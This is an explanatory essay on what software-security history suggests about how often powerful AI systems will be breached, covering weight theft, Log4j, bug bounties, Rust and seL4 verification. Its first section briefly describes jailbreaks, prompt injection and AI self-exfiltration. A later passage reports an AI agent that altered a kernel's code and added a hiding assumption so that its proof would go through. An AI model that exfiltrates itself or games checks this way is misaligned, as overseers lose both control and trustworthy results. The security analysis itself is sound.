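# What the security track record of ordinary software predicts about securing powerful AI systems

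## What counts as a compromised AI system, and what a base rate is

For decades, security researchers have counted the flaws in ordinary software, timed the repairs and surveyed organisations about break-ins. The main public catalogue of software flaws held 418,263 records when *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) drew on it in November 2026. Nothing on that scale exists for powerful AI systems. Only a handful of companies, usually called frontier AI companies, train the most capable models of their time, and most of them are young. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on AI risks in general as slow to emerge and hard to assess. Yet developers and governments have to decide now how much protection a model needs, which depends on how likely someone is to gain unauthorised access to it. So forecasters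 borrow numbers from elsewhere, and ordinary software is the obvious source.

Whether the loan is sound depends partly on what the forecaster means by "compromise". The word covers at least five different events.

### Five events under one word

The most discussed kind of compromise is theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Most routes to the weights are familiar. RAND, a US research organisation, listed 38 of them, and the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* summarises the list, which includes software flaws with and without an existing fix, and stolen login credentials. Sella Nevo, who worked on the RAND study, also discusses insiders and attacks through a supplier's software in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier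 AI models*. Theft by any of these routes fits the ordinary meaning of a breach, an incident in which an outsider or a disloyal insider obtains data or access.

Unauthorised use of a restricted model is less serious than theft of the model. Developers offer some models only to approved customers, and someone with a stolen password can use such a model without copying it. Banks and email providers call this account takeover. It is counted separately from theft mainly because it ends when the developer cuts off the account.

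An intruder may also get into a developer's business systems, such as payroll, customer records or internal messaging, without reaching a model. This is an ordinary breach, but it can expose valuable research. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, distinguishes a model's weights from "algorithmic secrets", the research insights behind the model. The most valuable of these secrets might fill only a few kilobytes, and Dean lists workplace messaging platforms as one way they could leak.

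Subverting a model through its inputs fits the pattern of a breach much less well. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) explains that a programmer writes a conventional program's rules, whereas training infers a model's rules from data, and a jailbreak exploits quirks in those inferred rules. There may be no faulty line of code to correct. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) writes that an attacker who can supply input can trigger misbehaviour, and that nobody yet knows how to remove that risk entirely. These attacks can still overlap with ordinary hacking. In an example from *Threat Modeling for AI*,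 a conventional code flaw lets an attacker alter what a model reads, which then makes a prompt injection possible.

The last event involves no outside attacker. A model under test may reach systems that its developer never meant it to touch. *Failure got cheap*, by the blogger lucavauda, describes one such case from July 2026. In the extreme version, which Dean calls self-exfiltration, an AI copies itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay. The AI may use the same techniques as any hacker, but breach statistics have no category for a product that breaks out by itself.

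Without these distinctions, a tally of "AI companies compromised" would count a payroll intrusion and a theft of model weights equally, and a forecast based on that tally would not separate minor incidents from possible catastrophes.

### The life of one vulnerability

Many ordinary breaches begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its owner meant to prevent. One of the best-documented vulnerabilities was in Log4j, a free component that programmers build into other software to record what it does. The dates for this case come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an inquiry that the US government commissioned.

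The flaw entered the code on 18 July 2013, when the volunteers who maintain Log4j accepted a feature from an outside contributor. The feature let Log4j fetch data from other servers while writing a log entry, without adequate limits on which servers. Programs log a lot of text from strangers, such as names typed into a login form, so a stranger who got the right string into a log could make the machine load and run code from a server they chose.

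More than eight years later, on 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw by email to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind Log4j. The email included a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the problem. An exploit is any working method or program that makes use of a vulnerability, and a good proof of concept is close to being one. Nobody can be sure that the engineer was the first to notice the flaw. According to *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair*, or *SoK* (2025), the exact time of discovery is often unknown, so statistics on "discovery" usually start from a report.

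Apache's developers put a preliminary fix into the public code on 5 December. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a redacted screenshot of an exploit on WeChat. The Board thought it plausible, though unproven, that someone had worked out the flaw from that fix. Reports of attacks followed, and Apache brought its official release forward to 10 December.

The CVE record became public the same day. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities, in which each entry is called a record. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the catalogue, and CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives the minimum contents of a published record: a number, a description and one public reference. A count of CVE records therefore covers only flaws that someone has found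 and reported, including thousands that nobody has attacked.

Attacks on the Log4j flaw began before the patch's release, which makes it a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix exists. (*SoK* applies the word to any vulnerability without a released patch, attacked or not.) Time to exploit is the interval from disclosure or patch to the first known attack, and it is negative when the attack comes first. For Log4j, the figure depends on whether one early sighting counts as an attack. One technology company saw the exploit in use on 1 December, nine days before the release, but judged that the traffic looked like a test of the Alibaba engineer's own demonstration code. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no other use before 9 December. Measured from the patch, the time to exploit is minus nine days if the early sighting counts and about minus one if it doesn't.

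CISA keeps a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have targeted, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attempts on honeypots, which are decoy machines researchers use to attract attackers. Scanning and published demonstration code do not count. A KEV entry is therefore good evidence that someone tried to exploit a flaw, but does not by itself show that a breach occurred. US federal agencies have to act on the list, and in June 2026 CISA (2026) revised the rules so that agencies fix high-risk flaws quickly and can put off the rest.

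Patch latency is how long users take to install a fix. Any figure for it needs to state whether the count starts on the day the fix came out or the day the flaw became known. The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in systems for a decade or more. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that about 13% of Log4j downloads in 2025, some 40 million, still contained the flaw almost four years after the fix. This overstates the exposure, because a download is not a running system that attackers can reach, but it does show that releasing a fix does not ensure people adopt it. An intruder who got in before the patch may also remain after it is installed. Dwell time is how long an intruder is inside a system before anyone detects them.

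Two later cases show how much the sequence varies. In December 2025 the developers of React, a popular website-building library, disclosed React2Shell, a flaw that let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. React (2025) published a day-by-day timeline, and Rapid7 (2025) reported that the flaw was added to the KEV list two days after disclosure. In 2026 a researcher at the security firm Theori, working with an AI code-analysis tool, found "Copy Fail", a flaw that gives any ordinary user of a Linux machine full control of it. The flaw had been in Linux for nine years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel...* (2026). The later dates come from a notice UCLA (2026) sent to its staff.

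| Stage | Log4j | React2Shell | Copy Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw enters the code | July 2013 | with version 19.0 | 2017 |
| Report reaches developers | 24 Nov 2021 | 29 Nov 2025 | 23 March 2026 |
| Developers write a fix | 5 Dec 2021 | 1 Dec 2025 | 1 April 2026 |
| Flaw becomes public | 9 Dec 2021 | 3 Dec 2025 | 29 April 2026 |
| Evidence of attacks | 1 or 9 Dec 2021 | by 5 Dec 2025 | by 30 April 2026 |

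In the Linux case, reports of attacks arrived within a day of the announcement, even though a fix had already been in the source code for four weeks.

### From a record to a forecast

A base rate is how often an event has happened per unit of exposure, such as breaches per company per year. The reference class is the set of past cases that the rate comes from. For example, to estimate how many employees of a leading US AI company would be leaking secrets to a foreign state, Dean started from 0.5%, roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to justify putting an AI company in the 2020s in the same class as a wartime weapons laboratory.

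Once there is a rate, a short formula turns it into a probability. Let r be the number of events per company per year, n the number of companies and t the number of years. The companies together accumulate n·t company-years of exposure, and the expected number of events is r·n·t. Now cut that exposure into k small slices. Each slice passes without an event with probability 1 − r·n·t/k, and the product of all k of these approaches exp(−r·n·t) as the slices shrink. That is the chance of no event at all, so

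P(at least one event) = 1 − exp(−r·n·t).

At an illustrative rate of 0.02 events per company-year, or one event per company every fifty years, five companies would have 0.3 expected events over three years. The chance of at least one event in the group would be 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%, even though the risk looks remote to each company. That chance rises to 78% at a rate of 0.1 and falls to 3% at a rate of 0.002, so the estimate depends heavily on the reference class used to set the rate.

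The same formula shows that the AI companies' own history is too short to establish the rate. Suppose five companies had each gone three years without a theft of weights. At a true rate of 0.2, or one theft per company every five years, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no thefts in those fifteen company-years. Any lower rate would make that result more likely, so it couldn't distinguish a serious danger from a negligible one.

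The formula also doesn't measure harm. When losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total, a company can know its breach rate well and still have little idea how much it could lose.

The formula also assumes that events are independent, which is doubtful given the software record. Thousands of other packages included Log4j, so a flaw in it exposed organisations everywhere in the same week. Flaws also cluster. Researchers reported four more in Log4j before the end of December 2021, and React (2025), in a follow-up notice on its own bug, called this common because people search the neighbouring code after a critical flaw is found. If the five companies in the example shared one weakness and were always compromised together, the chance of any event in three years would drop from 26% to about 6%, but the event would affect all five.

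The rate also has to stay constant. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) raised the forecast for 2026 CVE records from 43,757 to 65,632, an increase of half within months. Part of the growth may come from cataloguers working through old flaws, and a published flaw is not an attack, but a forecaster can hardly assume that the rate will stay the same. If the illustrative rate of 0.02 doubled in each of the two following years, the three-year chance would be 50%.

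Finally, the formula works only if the record includes every event. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no authoritative source on how much Log4j had been exploited, and many organisations were not collecting the information. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gathered 3,758 vulnerabilities with public evidence of exploitation and could date a fix for only 15.7% of them. Most of their exploitation dates were the days a catalogue listed the flaw. In their first attempt, 40% of the supposed exploitation dates were days when someone had published an exploit. Missing events make the measured rate too low. If observers catch only half the breaches, the true rate in the example is 0.04 and the chance is 45%. Theft of weights is especially easy to miss because the owner still has the original.

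Some researchers avoid using a single base rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) breaks attacks into steps and asks human experts, and language models playing experts, to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. A simulation then combines the estimates through repeated random draws. The method can handle attacks with no precedent, but it relies on judgement instead of counts.

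There are three views on how well the software record predicts the security of powerful AI systems. The first is that it predicts frequent compromise, because AI companies depend on the same kinds of code, networks and staff that attackers have always got past. The second is that the rate of compromise will depend on how much AI companies and their governments spend on security, because such spending has worked in parts of the record. The third is that ordinary software is the wrong reference class, because AI models learn their behaviour instead of following written rules, attract unusually powerful thieves and can act on their own.

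## The case that AI systems will be broken into as ordinary software has been

Some of the people who expect frequent compromises of AI systems have spent their careers breaking into software. One of them, who writes as elspood, has attacked and defended computer systems professionally since 2000. elspood's *Security Mindset* (2022) lists lessons for researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Most of its evidence concerns ordinary software, and in effect it explains why attackers keep getting in.

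### A tester's argument

A system will fail in any way that its designers didn't build it to withstand. As elspood used to tell programmers, "security doesn't happen by accident." Programmers usually picture a feature working, so elspood asked teams to write three "abuser stories" about how each new feature could fail, such as a customer ordering 2^64 + 1 items, paying minus $100 and asking for a refund, or typing code into the order details. Most engineers never adopted this way of thinking, but one or two enthusiasts on a team improved the team's chances a lot.

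Teams that do learn of an attack often block that one attack and leave the flaw in place. One client hired elspood to test its systems every year, and each report listed the same cross-site scripting flaw. In cross-site scripting, an attacker submits code to a website, the site includes it in a page, and other visitors' browsers run it. The client kept writing more elaborate filters to catch the previous year's attack, and elspood kept finding versions that the filters missed. The proper fix was to encode the text when adding it to the page, so that browsers would display it instead of running it. elspood still sees some use in lists of known attacks, because the industry needed many examples before most people understood the right fix. When a commenter objected that a few experts had known it from the beginning, elspood replied that even the small world of security professionals had been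 slow to pass the knowledge on.

Whether a company makes the proper repair depends on its leaders. elspood found that the most reliable predictor of how many security defects an organisation had was its leaders' support for security, mostly through the incentives they set. One employer threatened to fire any developer who marked a security flaw as closed without fixing it. The evidence is one person's experience, without figures. It also doesn't show that every company will fail, since those whose leaders care about security should do better than the rest.

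A company could in principle escape the cycle of attack and repair by proving its software secure. In practice, a good team may manage tests that run 95% of its code, which elspood calls a heroic effort, and running a line of code once doesn't show that it is safe on every input. elspood also says that the necessary proofs are impossible, citing the theorem that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). A commenter replied that the theorem rules out much less than that, and elspood agreed. A checker can return "secure", "insecure" or "can't tell", and programmers can rewrite their code until it returns "secure". The weaker claim that such proofs are rare and difficult is enough for this part of the argument. However, elspood did find ways to make roughly 80% of web-application flaws impossible for a developer to introduce.

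Finally, companies have little reason to pay for better protection if most of the harm from a breach falls on their customers. elspood gives the example of TJX, an American retailer that suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but whose share price soon recovered. One company's share price is weak evidence, and an AI company may have more reason to protect its model weights, because a thief who copies them takes its main product. But if the thief then used the model to attack other people, the company would suffer only part of the harm.

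### Why trying harder may not help

The client with the filters put effort into security every year, but into the wrong thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this kind of effort "ordinary paranoia".

Yudkowsky was building on *The Security Mindset* (2008), an essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm that came with a card to send off for the ants, and noticing that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote down. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, Yudkowsky treats imagining attacks as the easier half of security and doubting one's own assumptions as the harder half.

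The dialogue's main example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid hides the file, then encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere, and perhaps encrypts that key too. Seven hidden keys are hardly better than two, because a thief who can read the disk directly will probably get them all. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that the computer can calculate from the password but nobody can feasibly reverse. The computer can still check logins, and the design no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

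abramdemski, in *Security Mindset*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, explains why this matters: every assumption in a security argument is another chance to be wrong. If an argument rests on ten independent assumptions and each is 95% certain, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%. With three assumptions it is 86%.

MIRI's dialogue also explains why a product can work well for years and still be easy to attack. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. The chance that a random input is a bad one is

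10^100 / 10^2,400 = 10^−2,300.

The inputs that let an attacker break into a program can be so rare that trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program can choose inputs deliberately, and may find a harmful one in an afternoon. Ordinary testing and years of trouble-free use are therefore weak evidence that a program is secure.

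In Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a security expert estimates that securing a new kind of system adds at least two years or 50% to its development time, whichever is less, and calls even that very optimistic. The expert says that someone with a security mindset also needs roughly a co-founder's authority, because an adviser would have to win an argument over every feature, and that the company must be willing to leave features out. The expert's example is OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat any bug that could crash it as a critical security hole, and which does far less than its popular rival Ubuntu. These estimates come from a character in a dialogue, and readers challenged the general claim. One pointed to PayPal, which owed much of its success to fighting fraud, a problem its founders hadn't expected. Still, frontier AI companies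 are racing each other to build new kinds of systems, and Yudkowsky expects security to lose out in that situation.

### Would anything survive a million-dollar bounty?

Most of this is hard to check, but elspood also made a nearly testable prediction. elspood guessed that "no more than a few non-trivial pieces of software" could go a year without a payout under a million-dollar bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws.

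Several large companies have since published results. Apple announced its totals in October 2025. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* covers the company's reward programmes, and CyberMaterial reported the largest single award. Microsoft's figures come from eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). The last row of the table is a special challenge from the password manager company 1Password.

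| Programme | Period | Total paid | Largest award reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2020 to October 2025 | over $35 million | $500,000 |
| Google | 2025 | over $17 million | $250,000 |
| Microsoft | July 2025 to June 2026 | over $20 million | $200,000 |
| 1Password's $1 million challenge | 2022 to April 2024 | nothing | none |

If any payment counts, elspood was right about the three big companies by a wide margin. But by that standard, a program can fail the test without ever having exposed a customer's passwords. SecurityWeek reported in 2022 that 1Password's general bounty had made 115 payouts over four years, averaging $900 and all for minor flaws. Over a longer period, hundreds of attempts had failed to win its top prize of $100,000.

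The prediction does much worse if only million-dollar awards count. Apple's top prize was $1 million until it doubled in November 2025, and Apple mentioned several awards of $500,000 but none larger. Nobody had shown Apple a way to gain broad access to iCloud, its online storage service. To win 1Password's challenge, a researcher has to read a note in an account set up for the challenge. 1Password's page listed no rewards as of April 2024, and the company was still offering the prize under rules dated December 2024.

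An unclaimed prize is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Companies that are confident in their product are more likely to offer one. 1Password's rules forbid phishing, malware and attacks on members' accounts, all of which a real thief would try. According to Apple, the spyware used against iPhones costs millions of dollars to develop, so a million-dollar prize may not tempt anyone who can build it. Such attacks happen whether or not anyone has collected the top award. Other researchers who find flaws may refuse to take part. eSecurity Planet describes one who published zero-day exploits for Microsoft products after accusing the company of mishandling reports and withholding payment.

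Recent results for Google's Chrome browser also suggest that bounties leave many flaws undiscovered. Google has paid outsiders for finding flaws since 2010, yet TechSpot reported that two versions of Chrome in mid-2026 fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities between them, more than the previous 23 releases combined. *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that the security company XBOW earned that bounty in October for a complete attack on Chrome, which researchers built in six days with an OpenAI model.

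OpenAI has not put its products to elspood's test. Its base award for an exceptional critical flaw is up to $100,000, according to Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Other companies' AI products have already failed the easier version of the test for less money. At an event in Tokyo in April 2025, Google received more than 70 reports about its AI products and paid over $400,000. Microsoft's 2026 hacking contest found more than 80 serious flaws in its cloud and AI services, according to WindPress' *Zero Day Quest 2026*.

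### Old flaws plus new ones

The argument is that AI systems are harder to secure than ordinary software, so they should be even more likely to be broken into. AI models run on servers, operating systems and networks, so they inherit the flaws of all three, and they add their own, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection. AI companies now pay people to report both kinds of flaw. OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't meet its definition of a security vulnerability, and TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* describes a Google programme that covers prompt injection and "rogue behavior".

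Let S be the event that someone gets in through ordinary software, and M the event that someone subverts the model through its inputs. Then

P(S or M) = P(S) + P(M) − P(S and M) ≥ P(S).

This is certain for any single system, because adding ways to fail can't make failure less likely. But it doesn't follow that an AI company is at more risk than an average company, because an AI company could spend enough on conventional security to bring its P(S) well below the average. The sum also treats a jailbreak as no less serious than a theft of weights.

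elspood's own a fortiori argument was about alignment. Securing software is probably orders of magnitude easier than aligning an AI, the post says, and the industry hasn't managed even that. In the comments elspood was more cautious, calling alignment an "oblique or orthogonal" problem in many ways and allowing that researchers might solve it before anyone solves software security. (The alignment researcher Quintin Pope goes further and rejects security as a guide to machine learning.) This concession weakens the use of the software record to predict how models will behave. It leaves the case about break-ins alone, since an AI company's servers are ordinary computers and no analogy is needed.

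### From insecure software to a compromised company

Even if all complex software has flaws, attackers will compromise a particular system only if they want to attack it and can reach one of its flaws.

Attackers' interest raises the base rate of successful attacks, r, which is the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If two companies run identical software and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a company that faces one attempt a year has an annual risk of about 1%, while one that faces fifty has a risk of 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%.

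More than 2.35 billion Apple devices are active, and their software certainly has flaws. Yet the only attacks on the core of the iPhone's system that Apple sees in real use come from spyware historically associated with states, whose users target very few people. The average owner is fairly safe because nobody will spend millions of dollars to attack them. A frontier AI company is more like the few people spyware buyers target, because it holds something that a government or a rival might pay a great deal for.

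Reaching a useful flaw is harder than finding one. A bug in payroll software doesn't give an attacker access to the model weights if the two systems aren't connected. Attackers get around such barriers by combining flaws, including some that look harmless. In an example that MIRI's dialogue takes from the blog Freedom to Tinker, companies used to send email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies went nowhere. Someone registered the domain and began receiving bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

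Rough arithmetic shows how much a system's size matters. Suppose an attacker needs a usable flaw at each of four barriers, and each candidate flaw has an even chance of being usable. With one candidate at each barrier, the attacker gets through 0.5^4, or about 6%, of the time. With five independent candidates at each, the chance is (1 − 0.5^5)^4, or 88%. This is why elspood calls complexity the enemy of security. If the company ran less software around its weights and left only two candidates at each barrier, the attacker's chance would fall to 32%.

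## The case that the record shows security can be bought

A company that can cut an attacker's chance from 88% to 32% by running less software has some control over its own risk. On the hopeful reading of the software record, many companies have that control but few use it, so the average breach rate is a poor guide to the risk for those that do. Suppose nine companies in ten are breached at a rate of 10% a year and the careful tenth at 1%. The average is 9.1%, about nine times the rate for the careful companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar view of AI risk in general. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with fixed odds.

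### Fewer new flaws in Android

Some of the best figures come from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Programmers wrote most of it in C and C++, which leave them to keep track of where data sits in memory. Mistakes in doing so, called memory-safety flaws, can let an attacker read or overwrite data the program should protect, and sometimes take over the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of these flaws, mostly by rejecting faulty code before it runs.

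Google's developers started writing more of Android's new code in Rust instead of rewriting the platform. Android's own documentation describes a rewrite as infeasible because memory-unsafe code made up over 70% of the platform. Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown, a security company. By 2024 there were fewer than 50, according to The Hacker News (2025).

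The total could fall this fast with most of the old code still in place because flaws in old code get used up. Researchers keep finding and fixing them, and a fixed flaw rarely comes back. Let F be the number of flaws in a given year, d the fraction that people fix each year and a the number that new code adds. Then

F(next year) = (1 − d)·F + a.

If a stays large, the total settles at a/d, and developers can fix flaws for decades without making progress. If a falls to almost nothing, the total shrinks by the fraction d every year. Android's figures fit this pattern: the drop from 223 to 85 works out at about 27% a year, and the drop to 50 at about 26%. (These are flaws that people found, which track the flaws that remain only if people search about equally hard each year.)

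Google's latest figures, from November 2025, are in *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), which reports that memory-safety flaws had fallen below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Android then contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw, before release. This is a rate of 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in the C and C++ code. A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval, about 1.1 per million, is some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. Researchers have also had less time to search the Rust code, which makes its rate look lower, though probably not by a factor of hundreds.

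The safer code was also quicker to produce. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google's developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. So Google paid mainly for the training and tools needed to switch, and then recovered some of that money.

Other projects could have done the same, but most haven't. Android runs on the Linux kernel, and *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus 2026) puts Rust's share of that kernel at about 0.2%. In a 2026 talk, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman, a member of the Linux kernel's security team since 2005, told developers that they were beginning to face the consequences of decades without investment. Waiting for old code to improve with age is not enough by itself either, since the Copy Fail vulnerability remained in Linux for nine years. Rust also does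 much less to prevent bugs unrelated to memory safety, which now make up over 80% of the vulnerabilities found in Android.

### A kernel with a proof

A mathematical proof can rule out far more. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system with full control over the hardware. A single bug in a kernel can defeat every other protection. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved everything they could out of it, which left only about 8,700 lines of C.

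Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* how they proved the seL4 microkernel correct. They wrote an abstract specification, which states what the kernel should do, and a more detailed design. They then proved that the design does only what the specification allows, and that the C code does only what the design allows. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. Later proofs showed that the compiled machine code matches the C, that programs cannot alter data without permission, and that a suitably configured kernel doesn't leak information from one program to another.

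Verification uncovered 144 defects in the kernel's C code that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and moving the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 before verification began in earnest.

The proof's guarantees depend on Klein and colleagues' assumption that the hardware, start-up code, hand-written assembly code and cache management were all correct. The proof also doesn't cover programs that run on top of the kernel, or stop a person with a valid password from misusing their access. Still, it added protection that small size alone does not provide. Heiser (2026) points out in *seL4* that commercial microkernels without such proofs have had critical vulnerabilities.

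The total cost was $362 per line, or a little over $3 million for the whole kernel. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second team using the same methods could do it for $127 per line. They cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified to a lower standard. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post by the seL4 team, says that the kernel cost only two to three times as much as a similar one without a proof.

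These prices may not hold for larger programs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large projects, which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Changing a program also means updating its proofs, which took about a person-year after the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel.

### Whether AI makes proof cheap

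In a 2026 forum exchange, one commenter estimated the cost of bringing the rest of the world's software up to seL4's standard. At $400 per line, the 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would cost $16 billion, and the 250 million lines at the core of a Linux system would cost $100 billion. All the code in the world, at a wild guess of 500 billion lines, would cost $200 trillion. The commenter called the method extremely naive, and the real figures could be higher because verification gets more expensive per line as programs grow.

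Another commenter replied that these prices were for human labour, and that AI might do the work for less. This commenter also thought it would be more useful to leave Linux alone and write the missing software around seL4, such as network drivers and an encryption library, so that internet-connected devices could run on it. The first commenter doubted that AI could manage a large, poorly specified project, because the biggest example so far was a bad C compiler.

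Later results support the optimistic view. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed to prove a representative theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of feedback. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) had found that general coding agents such as Claude Code did better than systems built specially for writing proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then verified a whole teaching kernel, xv6, with AI agents writing the proofs (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026).

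xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, and nobody had designed it with verification in mind. The project took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. Even if both researchers did nothing else, that is a little over half a person-year, against about 20 for seL4's correctness proof. When they changed the kernel's code, an agent could repair the proofs within hours. The comparison is generous to AI, because the xv6 proof doesn't show that one program can't leak data to another, and seL4's does. But a fall in cost of this size would change the forum arithmetic a lot.

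People still had to decide what to prove and make sure that each theorem meant what they intended, because a proof checker can confirm only that a proof establishes its theorem. The two researchers' prompts were about three times as long as their paper. One agent, stuck on a function that contained a bug it hadn't noticed, changed the kernel's code and added an assumption that hid the problem. Late in the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about surviving a crash was empty, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original state at every restart. An agent had noted this in a long list that nobody had read in full.

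Bruce Schneier expects new software to benefit most. His *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) imagines AI writing programs on demand for a single user, who may delete them soon afterwards. Attackers would rarely get a copy to study, and developers could use AI to find and fix flaws before release. Old software is harder to secure because much of it has no security team and some devices cannot accept patches. Schneier also noted in April 2026 that AI-written programs were generally full of vulnerabilities.

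That last point worried the pessimist in the forum exchange, who expected companies to deploy hastily generated code straight away, with mistakes as basic as a database password on a public page. AI has made unproved code even cheaper than proofs. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* (Suiche, 2026) describes a kernel modelled on Windows that starts up and passes its own tests, but this is far from showing that it can withstand an attacker. The average program could therefore get worse while the best get much better. But an AI company needs strong guarantees for the software that stands between its model weights and everyone else, not for the average program. At seL4's original price, 100,000 lines of such software would cost about $36 million, or several times that if costs rise steeply with size.

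### Faster detection, except of spies

Companies also appear to have become faster at detecting break-ins. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates breaches, publishes the median dwell time in its cases every year. Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a system before being detected. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 146 days for 2015, 10 for 2023, 11 for 2024 and 14 for 2025. The median rose by four days between 2023 and 2025, but it was still about 90% lower in 2025 than in 2015.

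Better defence is only one possible cause of the shorter median. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand payment, so more ransomware in Mandiant's caseload would shorten the median even if companies had not got better at detecting intrusions. There is some evidence of real improvement, though. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that victims spotted the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases in 2025, up from 43% the year before.

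A decade of spending on detection seems to have worked much better against criminals in a hurry than against patient spies, who are the attackers most likely to want model weights. In espionage cases, and in cases where North Korean IT workers had got themselves hired under false pretences, the median time to detection was 122 days, almost nine times the overall figure and not far below the 2015 one. These intruders want to stay hidden, and some choose network equipment that ordinary monitoring tools don't cover.

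### Successes that nobody reports

Critics of the security mindset argue that people hear about security failures and almost never about successes. Newspapers report that thieves broke into a company, but not that thieves tried and gave up. Security experts also have an incentive to emphasize danger, because people remember a danger that an expert missed and forget a warning that came to nothing. Twenty breaches sound equally alarming whether they happened among a thousand companies (a rate of 2%) or a hundred thousand (0.02%).

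The usual reply is that the record also leaves out breaches that nobody notices. In 34% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from an outsider, and other victims were presumably never told. Kutscher describes intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days at organisations that kept their logs for only 90 days, so they could not work out how the attacker had got in.

These two biases don't cancel out. The first distorts impressions from news stories, and counting the companies that escaped corrects it. The second lowers the count of breaches itself, which no choice of denominator can fix. The second is the greater worry for secret theft of model weights. The evidence that security can be bought also has a selection problem, since Google had every reason to publicise Android's improvement and seL4 is famous because its proof succeeded. Both cases show what a determined organisation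 can achieve, but not how often heavy spending on security succeeds.

### Who bears the loss

If security can be bought, we need to explain why so many companies buy too little of it. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave the standard explanation in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), which is that the people who could fix a flaw are often not the people who suffer from it. His best-known example was fraud at cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could usually leave the customer with the loss. The American banks therefore had a reason to spend their security budgets well, and they suffered less fraud than the British banks while spending less on security.

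Anderson's second explanation was that buyers can't tell how secure a product is. If a secure product costs $120 to make and an insecure one costs $100, buyers won't pay the extra $20. The maker of the secure product then loses money or starts spending less on security.

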